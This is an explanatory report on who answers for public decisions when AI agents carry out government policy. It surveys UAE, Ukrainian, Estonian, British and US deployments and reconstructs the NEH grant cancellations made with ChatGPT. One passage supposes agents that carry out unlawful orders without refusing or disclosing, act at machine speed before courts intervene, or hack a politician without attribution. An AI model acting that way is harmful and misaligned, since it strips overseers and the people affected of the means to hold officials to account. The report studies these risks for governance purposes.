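# Who answers when autonomous AI agents carry out government policy

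## What does it mean for an AI agent to carry out policy end to end?

Accountability for AI agents in government concerns who must explain a public decision, and who can face consequences for it, when software does work that officials used to do. The executive (the elected or appointed leadership, such as a president, prime minister or minister) sets policy but seldom applies it to anyone directly. Subordinate officials carry out its orders by issuing letters, payments and refusals, and a superior, a court or a parliamentary committee can later ask them what they did and why. The Canadian and Australian governments have published guidance on software that could take over much of this work.

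An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps and acts through other software with little or no human direction. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) describes agents in similar terms and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over longer periods. The difference matters little for accountability, because a minister is delegating to software whether the work goes to one agent or twenty. In both cases, a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step, as the OECD's Working Group on Agentic AI in Government wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026).

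The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses meeting scheduling to illustrate four levels of autonomy. At the first level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for a person to approve. At the third, it books the meeting on a one-sentence instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user. At the fourth, it monitors people's availability, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. End-to-end execution belongs to the upper part of this scale. The agent carries out every step between the policy goal and the effect on a person, and no official decides the individual case.

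In an invented example, a minister orders a benefits agency to stop payments to people who no longer qualify. An AI agent drafts the criteria, searches the agency's records, selects 40,000 people, sends the letters, stops the money and answers the objections. It is wrong in 3% of cases, so 1,200 people lose money they are entitled to. No official opened any of their files beforehand. This goes well beyond the Canadian guide, which recommends mostly narrow internal work, with public servants making final decisions and authorising any consequential action.

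### How an agent differs from earlier government software

Public agencies have used computers to process cases for decades, and most research on automated government concerns systems unlike an agent. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems in public administration into five classes. Better accuracy alone does not put a system in a new class. The technical difference must change what an official, a citizen or an auditor can do, such as whether an auditor can inspect the logic behind a refusal.

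Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote. US states have run benefits platforms like this, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. These platforms typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software distorted the policy. If such a program had stopped the 1,200 payments, an investigator could look for the faulty rule and whoever wrote or approved it, although thousands of intersecting rules can make that search difficult.

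Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still read them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using a logistic regression, a formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, also learn from data, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what they have learned. A scoring model of either sort could rank benefit claimants by how likely they are to have lost their entitlement, and a caseworker would then open the files at the top.

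General-purpose systems include the large language models behind chatbots. Outside suppliers usually train them on broad data, and an agency adapts them to its own tasks. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave business owners guidance on regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. That advice could do harm only once somebody acted on it. A benefits official with a similar tool might ask for a draft letter, read it and decide whether to send it.

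An agentic system is usually a general-purpose model with access to other software, which lets it pursue a goal through a sequence of actions. Rystrøm and colleagues give Estonia's Bürokratt as an early example. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and Estonia is adding a language model so that it can query public databases to handle complex requests.

Some government agencies were deciding individual cases without an official before AI agents existed. Bovens and Zouridis, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), observed that the officials who once handled cases in some agencies had already disappeared, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, in *Automated Discretion* (2020), give tax departments, social security agencies and the collectors of traffic fines as examples. When a fixed program decides cases, there is no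 caseworker to question, but someone still wrote the rule it applies. In the benefits example, the agent also writes the rule, and the minister's order supplies only a purpose. Burke, a UK civil servant, argues in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that this is what is new about agents, because automated systems have always acted, but an agent can pursue an abstract goal through a chain of decisions that nobody designed or approved in advance.

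### Where oversight moves

An official can check each output of a scoring model or chatbot before it affects anyone. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that with agents, people instead monitor a process as it runs and step in if something looks wrong. They conclude that findings about such chatbots do not transfer to agents that act across several systems without a person reviewing each output.

Government guidance already has terms for these arrangements. In the Canadian guide, "human-in-the-loop" means that an agent may draft or recommend, and a person approves or corrects at defined points. The strict version is human sign-off, which requires an official to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives "human-on-the-loop" as one model for agents, in which the system runs autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. An agent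 can still carry out policy end to end with a human on the loop, but not if an official must decide each stop. An on-the-loop supervisor watching a dashboard might notice 40,000 stops where the agency had expected 15,000, but would be unlikely to notice that one particular claimant still qualified.

The claim that findings do not transfer is inferred from how the systems work, without experiments on agents in government to support it. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government, published between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen studied black-box systems, eleven studied general-purpose ones and none studied an agentic system. Another 50 gave too little detail to classify the system. Selecting papers by citations favors older ones, as Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge, so studies of agents may exist outside the sample.

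Rystrøm and colleagues' argument is most convincing for safeguards that rely on a person reading the system's output. An explanation next to a risk score may help a caseworker spot a mistake, but only if a caseworker looks at the score. The argument is weaker for findings that never depended on a reviewer, such as whom citizens blame after a wrongful refusal. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that a carefully scoped finding about one type of system can hold for others.

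Scale is the usual reason for giving up individual review. Burke expects agents to assess planning applications or eligibility for services at a speed and volume that make case-by-case review practically impossible. That may be true of some programmes, but not obviously of the benefits example. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 40,000 files would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly a month's work for forty officials. An agency might find this too expensive, but it would then be choosing to forgo individual decisions.

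### What accountability consists of

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to praise good government.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. In the benefits example, it might be the minister, the agency or one of its managers. The forum is the body the actor answers to. Bovens distinguishes five kinds: political forums such as legislatures, voters and the media; courts; administrative bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen; professional associations; and interest groups and other stakeholders. They apply different standards. A court would ask whether the agency had legal grounds to stop a payment, while an auditor might ask whether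 the whole exercise saved money.

An explanation counts only if the actor is obliged, formally or informally, to give it to a particular forum. A press release about savings would not count. The forum must then be able to question the explanation, for example by asking why an unanswered letter was treated as proof that someone no longer qualified. It then passes judgement, favourable or not. The actor may face fines, disciplinary measures, forced resignation or damaging publicity, though the forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman who uncovers the 1,200 errors may have no power to punish anyone but can prompt a parliament to act. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough, even if none follow, but without it the actor is merely supplying information.

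Openness alone is therefore insufficient. The agency could publish the agent's entire action log, the stored record of its instructions, inputs, intermediate text and actions, without obliging anyone to defend what the log contains. Bovens regards such transparency as an important prerequisite because it can give forums the information they need. Control is also insufficient, because an official who can switch the agent off may still owe nobody an explanation for the payments it has already stopped.

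Answerability is the duty to explain and be open to questions. Bovens associates the word with the questioning stage, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* associates it with giving reasons. The definition here covers both. Liability is legal exposure to damages, punishment or dismissal. Either can exist without the other, so the agency might compensate all 1,200 people without anyone explaining how the errors arose, or a minister might give parliament a full explanation without being liable.

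Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which usually depends on what they knew and could control. A minister who resigns over the stops may have answered fully for them and still not deserve blame. Some philosophers hold that autonomous systems can create a responsibility gap, in which someone seemingly should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions.

### The chain from voter to official

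In a parliamentary democracy, Bovens explains, voters delegate authority to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, with civil servants answering to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament, in some sense, to voters at elections. Everyone in the middle is therefore an actor in one relationship and a forum in the next. In a presidential system voters also choose the head of the executive, but the links inside the administration are similar.

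The benefits example leaves the upper part of this chain standing and empties the lower part:

| Relationship | When caseworkers decide | When the agent acts end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislature | Voters judge representatives at elections | No change |
| Legislature and minister | Members question the minister about the stops | No formal change |
| Minister and agency head | The agency head reports what staff decided and why | The agency head reports from settings, totals and logs |
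| Managers and caseworkers | A manager asks a caseworker to justify a stop | No caseworker made the decision |
| Agency and claimant | An official reads the objection | The agent answers the objection |

The last row matters because officials often first learn of a mistake from an objection. In the example, the agent also handles objections, so a wrong stop can pass through the agency twice without anyone there considering whether it was right.

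The agent cannot take the caseworker's place as the actor either. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that bureaucratic discipline relies on officials who respond to penalties because they value their rank, income and liberty. An agent has no career to lose, and although its operators can retrain it or restrict its permissions, which may well prevent the next error, this is control in Bovens's sense and puts nobody under a duty to explain.

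Even when humans do all the work, outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what to a policy that many officials handled. This is known as the problem of many hands. Forums can hold the organisation to account as a body or start with the person at the top, and they can still do either when an agent does the work. Bovens considers it morally more adequate to judge each official by their own contribution. For the 1,200 wrong stops, that would mean looking beyond the individual cases to whoever approved the use of the agent, worded its goal, set its permissions or watched it run.

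Opinions differ on how serious the loss is. Burke thinks agents stretch the chain without removing it, but he warns that people who lose out may find no particular decision to contest and no official to complain to. Schmitz and Bryson call such gaps "ethics sinks" and attribute them to bad design of the technology or the institution, rather than to any necessary effect of using AI. The Canadian guide takes a similar position in practice, holding a designated human owner accountable even when an agent acts autonomously within its approved permissions.

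A designated owner gives a parliament or a court someone to summon, though that owner would know far less than a caseworker about any one of the 1,200 people. The owner could describe the goal, the permissions and the log entries, but could not give a personal reason for stopping that person's payment, because he or she never considered it.

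## How far have governments gone in letting AI agents act?

The United Arab Emirates has promised more than most governments. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". If that is meant literally, AI agents would carry out tasks from start to finish across much of a national government. The legislation that followed is more cautious, and most of the work so far has been preparation.

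The 50% target is hard to interpret. The April text counts sectors, services and operations together, while in October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, spoke of agents delivering half of all federal services (Khalil, 2026). Neither version specifies how much of a service an agent must handle for the service to count. A licence renewal might count even if an agent only collects the documents and an official still makes the decision. The government could therefore reach 50% even if agents carried out no service from start to finish.

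In November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy with further targets, which Gokulan lists in *UAE's next AI leap*: train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time government operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and run at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. An agency that already decides 97% of cases correctly cannot become 90% more accurate, so the accuracy target may mean 90% fewer errors. In that case, the invented benefits agency would wrongly stop 120 people's payments instead of 1,200.

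### What is running in the Emirates

In May 2026 the UAE's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was operating about 140 agentic assistants, according to its minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi. In a speech that the state news agency WAM covered in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), he compared an agent to an extra team member who carries out assigned tasks exactly as instructed. That sounds like a tool for staff, but the figure of 140 does not show whether any of the assistants decides cases about members of the public.

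The wider rollout is at an earlier stage. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, reports that the government unveiled four operational agents in May and in June gave 50 federal entities 90 days to build their own. The project's first phase was mostly training staff and assessing which services and tasks to convert. In September a ministerial council cleared the project to begin implementation. The newsletter gives tax auditing and procurement as examples of the earlier work. An agent that chose which companies to audit could do far more harm than one that drafted tender documents, so it is hard to judge an agent's risk from its area of government alone.

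The November strategy came with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities are to build and run their agents, and two days later the government named 17 companies and organisations as its first partners. The most visible product will be Mira, a personal assistant that the government plans to offer from March 2027. Al Bayan's *Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) describes it as a single interface to all government services, on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. Users will ask for a service in their own words. Federal entities must connect their services to Mira on timetables that the Cabinet approves.

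Senior levels of the administration are also starting to use agents. In September the Cabinet launched an AI adviser for its own work, according to the Dubai Media Office. A month earlier, more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using agents in policymaking and strategic forecasting, under the principle "human leads, AI enables", as ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). These systems advise leaders and do not act on the public directly. They could still complicate accountability if one agent drafted a policy and another applied it, because officials would then have contributed less to both steps.

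### Whom the Emirati rules make responsible

The official texts name many people. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Each ministry or federal entity has a team under its minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each team sets targets and chooses indicators to measure progress.

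Ministers and directors general answer mainly for adopting the technology. Under the April announcement, the government assesses them on their ability to make the change and how fast they make it. A minister can therefore expect to be asked why few services have moved to agents, but the announcement does not mention explaining a wrongful refusal. Assessing speed also gives ministers a reason to drop human sign-off wherever it slows things down. A team could counter this by including error rates among its indicators. Even then, ministers would answer chiefly to the country's leadership, because the partly elected Federal National Council is mainly advisory.

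On 8 December 2026 the UAE government published a decree-law that allows federal entities to use AI in their legal functions and decisions without amendments to each separate law. As Al Amir explains in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, this does not count as transferring or delegating an entity's powers to the software, and the competent authorities remain responsible. AI may analyse cases and recommend outcomes, but it may not exercise discretionary powers. People must be told of any substantive role AI played in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object, appeal and request a review.

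How much an agent may do depends largely on what counts as discretion. If everyone who holds a valid permit and has paid a fee is legally entitled to a renewal, the official has nothing to weigh, and an agent might be able to renew or refuse. If the decision depends on whether an applicant has "good reason" for missing a deadline, someone must exercise judgement. Many decisions fall between the two, because even a fixed rule can depend on disputed facts. In the benefits example, the decree-law seems to prevent the agent from choosing the criteria for stopping payments, but it is less clear whether the agent could apply criteria that an official had approved.

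Press accounts of the human role also differ. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) summarises the law as requiring human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures. Al Amir describes oversight in proportion to the risks of the use and the system's autonomy. Under a strict reading of the first account, an official would look at every refusal. The second could allow an official to supervise thousands of low-risk refusals from a dashboard. The Cabinet has not yet issued the general regulations, which could settle the matter, and it may also set separate rules for particular entities or sectors.

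Al Olama described a federal "control tower" that records the agents' actions and decision-making so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously. This combines two safeguards from the previous section, an action log and a human on the loop. It may catch an agent that strays from its task, and it could supply evidence to an auditor or a court, but it does not determine who must explain the record to the person affected. Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reported in June, before the decree-law, that experts were warning that governance frameworks needed to become operational controls. The control tower is a step towards that, but the decree-law still depends largely on regulations yet to be issued.

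### Agents that act when a person asks

Unlike the benefits agency in the invented example, which acts against people who asked for nothing, most public-facing government agents help deliver a service that someone has requested. In *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) call these "citizen agents" and give Ukraine's Diia.AI, Abu Dhabi's TAMM and Estonia's Bürokratt as government examples.

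Diia.AI, which Ukraine's digital ministry launched in September 2025, carries out services through a chat window. Its first service was an income certificate, which a user could request in a sentence. The agent carries out this service end to end in a narrow sense, because no official considers the request before the certificate arrives. But it has almost no discretion, since the certificate reproduces what a state register already contains. A refusal would normally mean that the system had found no matching record. That can be a serious problem for someone who needs the certificate for a loan or a benefit, and the remedy is for the authority that keeps the register to correct it.

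Parazzoli and Monge describe TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, as building conversational access to processes that cross several agencies. In October 2025 the emirate added AutoGov, a feature that handles recurring chores such as licence renewals and bill payments for users who opt in. The agent can start a transaction by itself, but only within the user's instructions. If an unpaid fine blocks a renewal, the block probably comes from a fixed rule in an older system rather than from the agent. Abu Dhabi markets AutoGov as an "AI public servant", and Albania has gone further by giving a system called Diella the title of minister, but these titles don't show what the software is allowed to decide.

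Bürokratt does less on its own, even with its new access to public databases, because retrieving a person's record involves much less than ruling on their claim. Estonia's databases have long been linked, which makes this access easier to build than it would be elsewhere. An error is most likely to leave someone with wrong information, which can harm them if they miss a deadline as a result.

In assigning responsibility, Parazzoli and Monge distinguish between agents that a government deploys and agents that citizens bring themselves. A government that procures and hosts an agent and controls its data is also accountable for it. This identifies the responsible institution, but they treat the decision rules needed to make it accountable in practice as an open question. When a citizen's own software files an application, the government cannot inspect the agent's reasoning or be sure that the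 citizen meant to submit what the agent sent.

Such outside agents may also push governments towards end-to-end execution. Parazzoli and Monge note that these agents can file applications, appeals and information requests at machine speed. An agency that receives ten times as many appeals with the same staff will be tempted to let an agent answer them. For now, outside agents have limited access to public services. RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries, found that in every country AI systems were better at describing public services than agents were at reaching them, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries. RADAR does not measure what governments' own agents do.

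### British and American deployments

In January 2026 the British government announced that the AI company Anthropic would help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for jobseekers. The assistant is meant to guide people through services and point them to support, but not to decide benefit claims.

American agencies have brought AI closer to consequential decisions. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, offered all its staff agentic tools for multi-step work, including product reviews and inspections. Use is voluntary, and the agency said the tools had built-in human oversight. An agent that gathers and summarises the evidence could strongly influence whether a medicine reaches the market, but an official is still answerable for approving it. Officials also made the final choice in 2025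 when they used a chatbot to pick which US humanities grants to terminate.

In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. The software need not be an agent in the sense used here. It can help to approve a request, but the rules require a licensed clinician to make any finding that Medicare should not pay. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a motive to refuse. A patient can at least ask which clinician made the finding, although a clinician who reviews many files quickly may add little to the software's recommendation.

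This asymmetry between approvals and refusals is a sensible way to limit harm when a wrong approval costs only money. It would be less sensible for approving medicines or building permits, where a mistake could injure people other than the applicant.

The table orders the systems by how much discretion the task involves, which also roughly tracks how much harm an error could do.

| Task | Example | Discretion involved | Likely harm from an error | Who decides |
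|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Bürokratt; planned GOV.UK assistant | None over the case | Wrong advice, missed deadlines | The existing authority |
| Issuing a document from a register | Diia.AI's income certificate | Almost none | A wrong or missing document | Nobody case by case; the register fixes the content |
| Renewing, paying and booking | TAMM; Mira, if it works as planned | Little, within the user's request | A lapsed licence or mistaken payment | Mostly fixed rules |
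| Preparing a contested decision | FDA tools; Medicare screening | Considerable | An unsafe product or untreated patient | An official or clinician |
| Setting criteria and stopping payments | The invented benefits agency | Extensive | Loss of income | The agent |

### Why the OECD set up a working group

In September 2026, officials from several governments introduced a new OECD working group on agentic AI in government. They explained that AI capabilities are developing faster than the governance needed to keep the systems safe, secure and trustworthy. The group sits under a committee of senior digital government officials, but its members say this shared problem brought them together more than any formal mandate did. They come from different legal and administrative traditions and do not expect agents to develop in the same way everywhere.

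The group's stated goal is to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice. Two years after many governments began adopting chatbots, and five months after the Emirati announcement, officials who run national digital services still have no shared model of who should approve an agent's powers, supervise it and answer for its mistakes. The group's views do not commit the OECD or its member countries.

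A more basic gap is in governments' records of the AI they use. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, most often in internal processes and public services. It also found that limited internal inventories of AI uses were holding back transparency and governance, and that difficulty measuring results had contributed to the spread of pilots with little potential to grow. These findings cover all kinds of AI, not only agents. If a government has no full list of its AI systems, a parliament will struggle to find out which ones act without an official.

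### How much end-to-end execution exists today

Where agents already carry out a government task from start to finish, the task is narrow. Diia.AI's certificate is the clearest example, and TAMM's automatic renewals come close. In both cases, the person wants the outcome, the law or a database largely determines it, and a mistake can usually be reversed.

None of the programmes described above has publicly shown an agent that by itself turns a minister's broad goal into criteria, applies them to individuals and sends out refusals or penalties. An agency could be running one without disclosing it, and the weak inventories make that hard to rule out. The Emirati announcement of April 2026 suggests a move towards such agents, but the decree-law of December keeps discretionary powers with officials. The Cabinet will have to settle in its coming regulations whether an agent may refuse someone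 under a fixed rule before any official has seen the case.

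## What do human subordinates do that lets others hold a leader to account?

Rules that keep officials in the process, such as the Emirati decree-law, can prevent bad decisions. Officials also matter because they know what their superiors asked for. A leader rarely opens an individual file, so a court or parliament usually has to rely on someone lower down to learn what the leader intended.

Subordinates can help others hold a leader to account by refusing an order, leaving a record of who asked for what, disclosing wrongdoing, testifying about it and facing punishment for their part in it.

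### How subordinates put pressure on a leader

Suppose the minister in the benefits example tells the agency head to stop paying anyone who leaves a letter unanswered for two weeks, and the agency head believes this is unlawful. Refusing may not save any payments, because the minister can find a more willing official. But the minister must first overrule, replace or dismiss the agency head, which gives journalists and opposition members something to ask about. Even if the agency head only asks for the order in writing, the minister has to decide whether to sign it. The drawback is that officials can use the same power to stall lawful policies that voters chose.

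Subordinates create records mostly through ordinary work. Stopping 40,000 payments by hand takes many people, who write to each other to settle the criteria, budget and dates. Some also write to protect themselves, noting in an email that they are acting on the minister's instructions. An auditor can later use these messages to work out what the minister knew and when. A minister who expects this has a reason to avoid orders that would look bad if discovered, or at least to give them by phone rather than in writing.

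Disclosure matters most when nobody outside the agency knows there is anything to investigate. Each claimant sees only their own letter, but a caseworker who sees many cases can tell a newspaper that the agency is cutting off hundreds of people who still qualify. The minister must then respond at a time someone else chose.

Unlike a document, a witness can answer follow-up questions. An official under oath can explain an ambiguous phrase, describe a conversation that nobody wrote down, or admit that the reason given in a letter was not the real one. Some witnesses still lie, but doing so is riskier because lying under oath is a crime.

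An official who could lose a job or go to prison for carrying out an unlawful order has a reason to refuse it. Once the harm is done, the same official has a reason to say who gave the order, because sharing the blame is better than carrying it alone and prosecutors may offer leniency in return. Fear of punishment helped persuade John Dean, President Richard Nixon's White House counsel, to testify about the Watergate cover-up. He announced in April 1973 that he would not become a scapegoat, and in June he told a Senate committee that Nixon had taken part. It was Dean's word against Nixon's until a second aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed under questioning that Nixon had been taping his conversations. The tapes largely confirmed Dean's account.

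### Would an AI agent resist or disclose?

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that AI systems in the US executive branch would by default do neither. The three legal scholars do not oppose AI in government, and some want it to have an extensive role. They worry that American checks on a president may assume he has to act through people, whose interests and consciences differ from his own. They describe four structural risks.

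Human officials are more likely than AI agents to resist unlawful or unpopular orders. They have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, could face prosecution under a later president if they break it, and bring their own moral and political commitments to work. None of these incentives apply to software. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimise AI agents for obedience to the officials they serve, and ultimately to the president.

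They also expect fewer scandals to come to light. They cite five cases that the public learned about because employees or officers spoke up: the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers on the history of that war, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, and Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let guns reach traffickers. A government would build its AI systems to keep secrets, and officials who understand this may give those systems their most controversial work.

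The third risk is that agents could complete a large, coordinated action before a court had time to stop it. The people harmed would have to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government. The last risk is that an agent acting online need not reveal that it belongs to the government. If it hacked a rival politician, investigators might struggle to connect the attack to the official behind it.

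This is a forecast of what governments will want from agents, and it describes only the default, since a legislature could require agents built to refuse or report unlawful orders. The forecast seems more likely to hold for disclosure than for resistance. Commercial models already decline some requests, and an agency can accept that, but few agencies would buy software that might send their files to a newspaper. Two young political appointees created problems of both speed and attribution at a small American agency in 2025, using a chatbot, some spreadsheets and a bulk mailing.

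### The humanities grants case

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, books, museums and archives. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass termination since the agency's founding in 1965. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal district court in New York ruled for them. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

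In January and February 2025 the president issued executive orders telling agencies to cut spending and to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. In response, NEH staff rated every grant made since January 2021 for its connection to these subjects. On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body within the Executive Office of the President. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

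Fox then looked for DEI in grants where NEH staff had found none. He submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT, according to a list of exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026). He asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. ChatGPT returned a yes for a whaling museum's exhibition, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts. It also returned a yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but a no for a reading programme with veterans in West Texas.

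Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald replied that grants with no DEI component should continue, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the notices himself, from an email address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. On 3 April he reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

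The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. They did not show who had selected the grants, what criteria they had used or that AI had played any part. McMahon ordered the government to supply the rest and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence themselves. About 3,700 more documents followed. In pretrial depositions in January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Adam Wolfson under oath. Wolfson was the NEH's assistant chair for programmes at the time of the cancellations.

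| Witness | What the documents showed | What the deposition added |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | The prompt, ChatGPT's answers and the lists he made from them | He did not know what ChatGPT understood by DEI, took no steps to prevent racial discrimination, and agreed with answers that turned on race |
| Cavanaugh | An email from Fox telling McDonald of "pressure from the top" | The White House had applied no such pressure; the phrase was a tactic to hurry McDonald |
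| McDonald | His name on the notices, and his email calling the choice DOGE's | He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and could not explain why some grants survived |
| Wolfson | A staff review confined to subjects in the executive orders | DOGE widened the search to anything outside the new administration's priorities; in two decades he could recall only a couple of earlier terminations |

Cavanaugh testified that neither the White House nor the budget office had intervened to hurry the cancellations, and McMahon accepted this. His testimony cleared the leadership, whereas anyone reading Fox's email alone would conclude that the White House had intervened. A loyal subordinate might say the same thing to protect a superior, but lawyers could at least question Cavanaugh about it.

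Fox's testimony ruled out the defence that someone had read ChatGPT's answers critically before acting, a possibility that the spreadsheet of those answers had left open. Lawyers asked Fox about a planned documentary on the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, and he agreed that it counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". Neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

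McDonald's email helped the plaintiffs more than his testimony did. He testified that he had been "the final decider", as the government maintained throughout. But on 1 April 2025 he had written to Fox that, "as you've made clear, it's your decision" whether to stop funding any of the projects. Wolfson admitted that this was hard to reconcile with McDonald having made the decision. McMahon gave the email more weight, holding that testimony so plainly contradicted by documents did not create a real factual dispute. DOGE had also announced the cancellations and savings of $163 million on social media in May 2025, though the government's lawyers later told the court that the NEH had made the decision.

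The public could watch the depositions too. In March 2026 McMahon allowed the plaintiffs to post the videos online because they concerned the conduct of public officials in their official roles, according to ACLS's *Ruling Allows Online Publication of Deposition Videos in NEH Funding Case* (2026).

### Three grounds, and the attempt to blame ChatGPT

McMahon decided the case without a trial and found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), because Congress gave authority over grants to the NEH's chair, not to DOGE. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising grantees for views that officials associated with DEI and for a perceived link to the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and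 other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

The government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this outright, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE's staff had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. She compared the argument to that of lawyers who file invented citations and then blame the AI that produced them. In discussing equal protection, she added that the government makes AI-generated classifications its own when it adopts them in official action.

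Her order declared the cancellations void and barred the government from enforcing them, but it did not require immediate payment of the money. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and ACLS told grantees that the government still had to comply during the appeal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the scholarly associations had already appealed in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed some of their claims. Those claims concerned closed programmes and staff cuts at the NEH.

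The president signed the public executive orders, and McDonald's notes for a meeting in April 2025 described the cancelled grants as ones that "the President does not like". But McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel, and that the orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. Her ruling therefore holds the administration to account without finding that the president ordered the cancellation of any particular grant.

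### What could the court have learned from an agent?

Suppose DOGE had given an AI agent the executive orders, the grants database and an email account, and told it to cancel every grant that conflicted with the president's priorities. The agent chooses the criteria, reads the descriptions, writes the notices and sends them. Nobody at DOGE or the NEH looks at an individual grant.

The court would still have a good deal of evidence: the executive orders, the notices, the instruction and, if someone had kept it, an action log with a stated reason for each cancellation. Fox's spreadsheets were a crude version of such a log. Their columns headed "DEI Rationale" and entries based on a project's concern with Black or Jewish history supplied much of the proof of discrimination. McMahon would have learned far more from a complete log than from the first 27 documents. The plaintiffs might have done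 nearly as well on both constitutional grounds, provided the court treated criteria that the agent devised as the government's own. McMahon's reasoning points toward that treatment, but it relied partly on Fox having written the criterion himself.

The finding that DOGE had usurped the chairman's authority would have been much harder to reach. It depended on evidence that people had disagreed: McDonald's email, the rejection of his advice and the threat to go ahead without him. A log could show whose account launched the agent and whether the chairman had clicked "approve". If McDonald had clicked it himself after a phone call from DOGE, the log might contain no trace of DOGE.

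McDonald's objection did not stop the mass cancellation, but it did produce the email that discredited the government's account. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast so that government employees would not drag their feet, and complained that the NEH had taken two or three weeks. An AI agent would have saved DOGE those weeks, but the plaintiffs would not have had the messages that officials exchanged during them.

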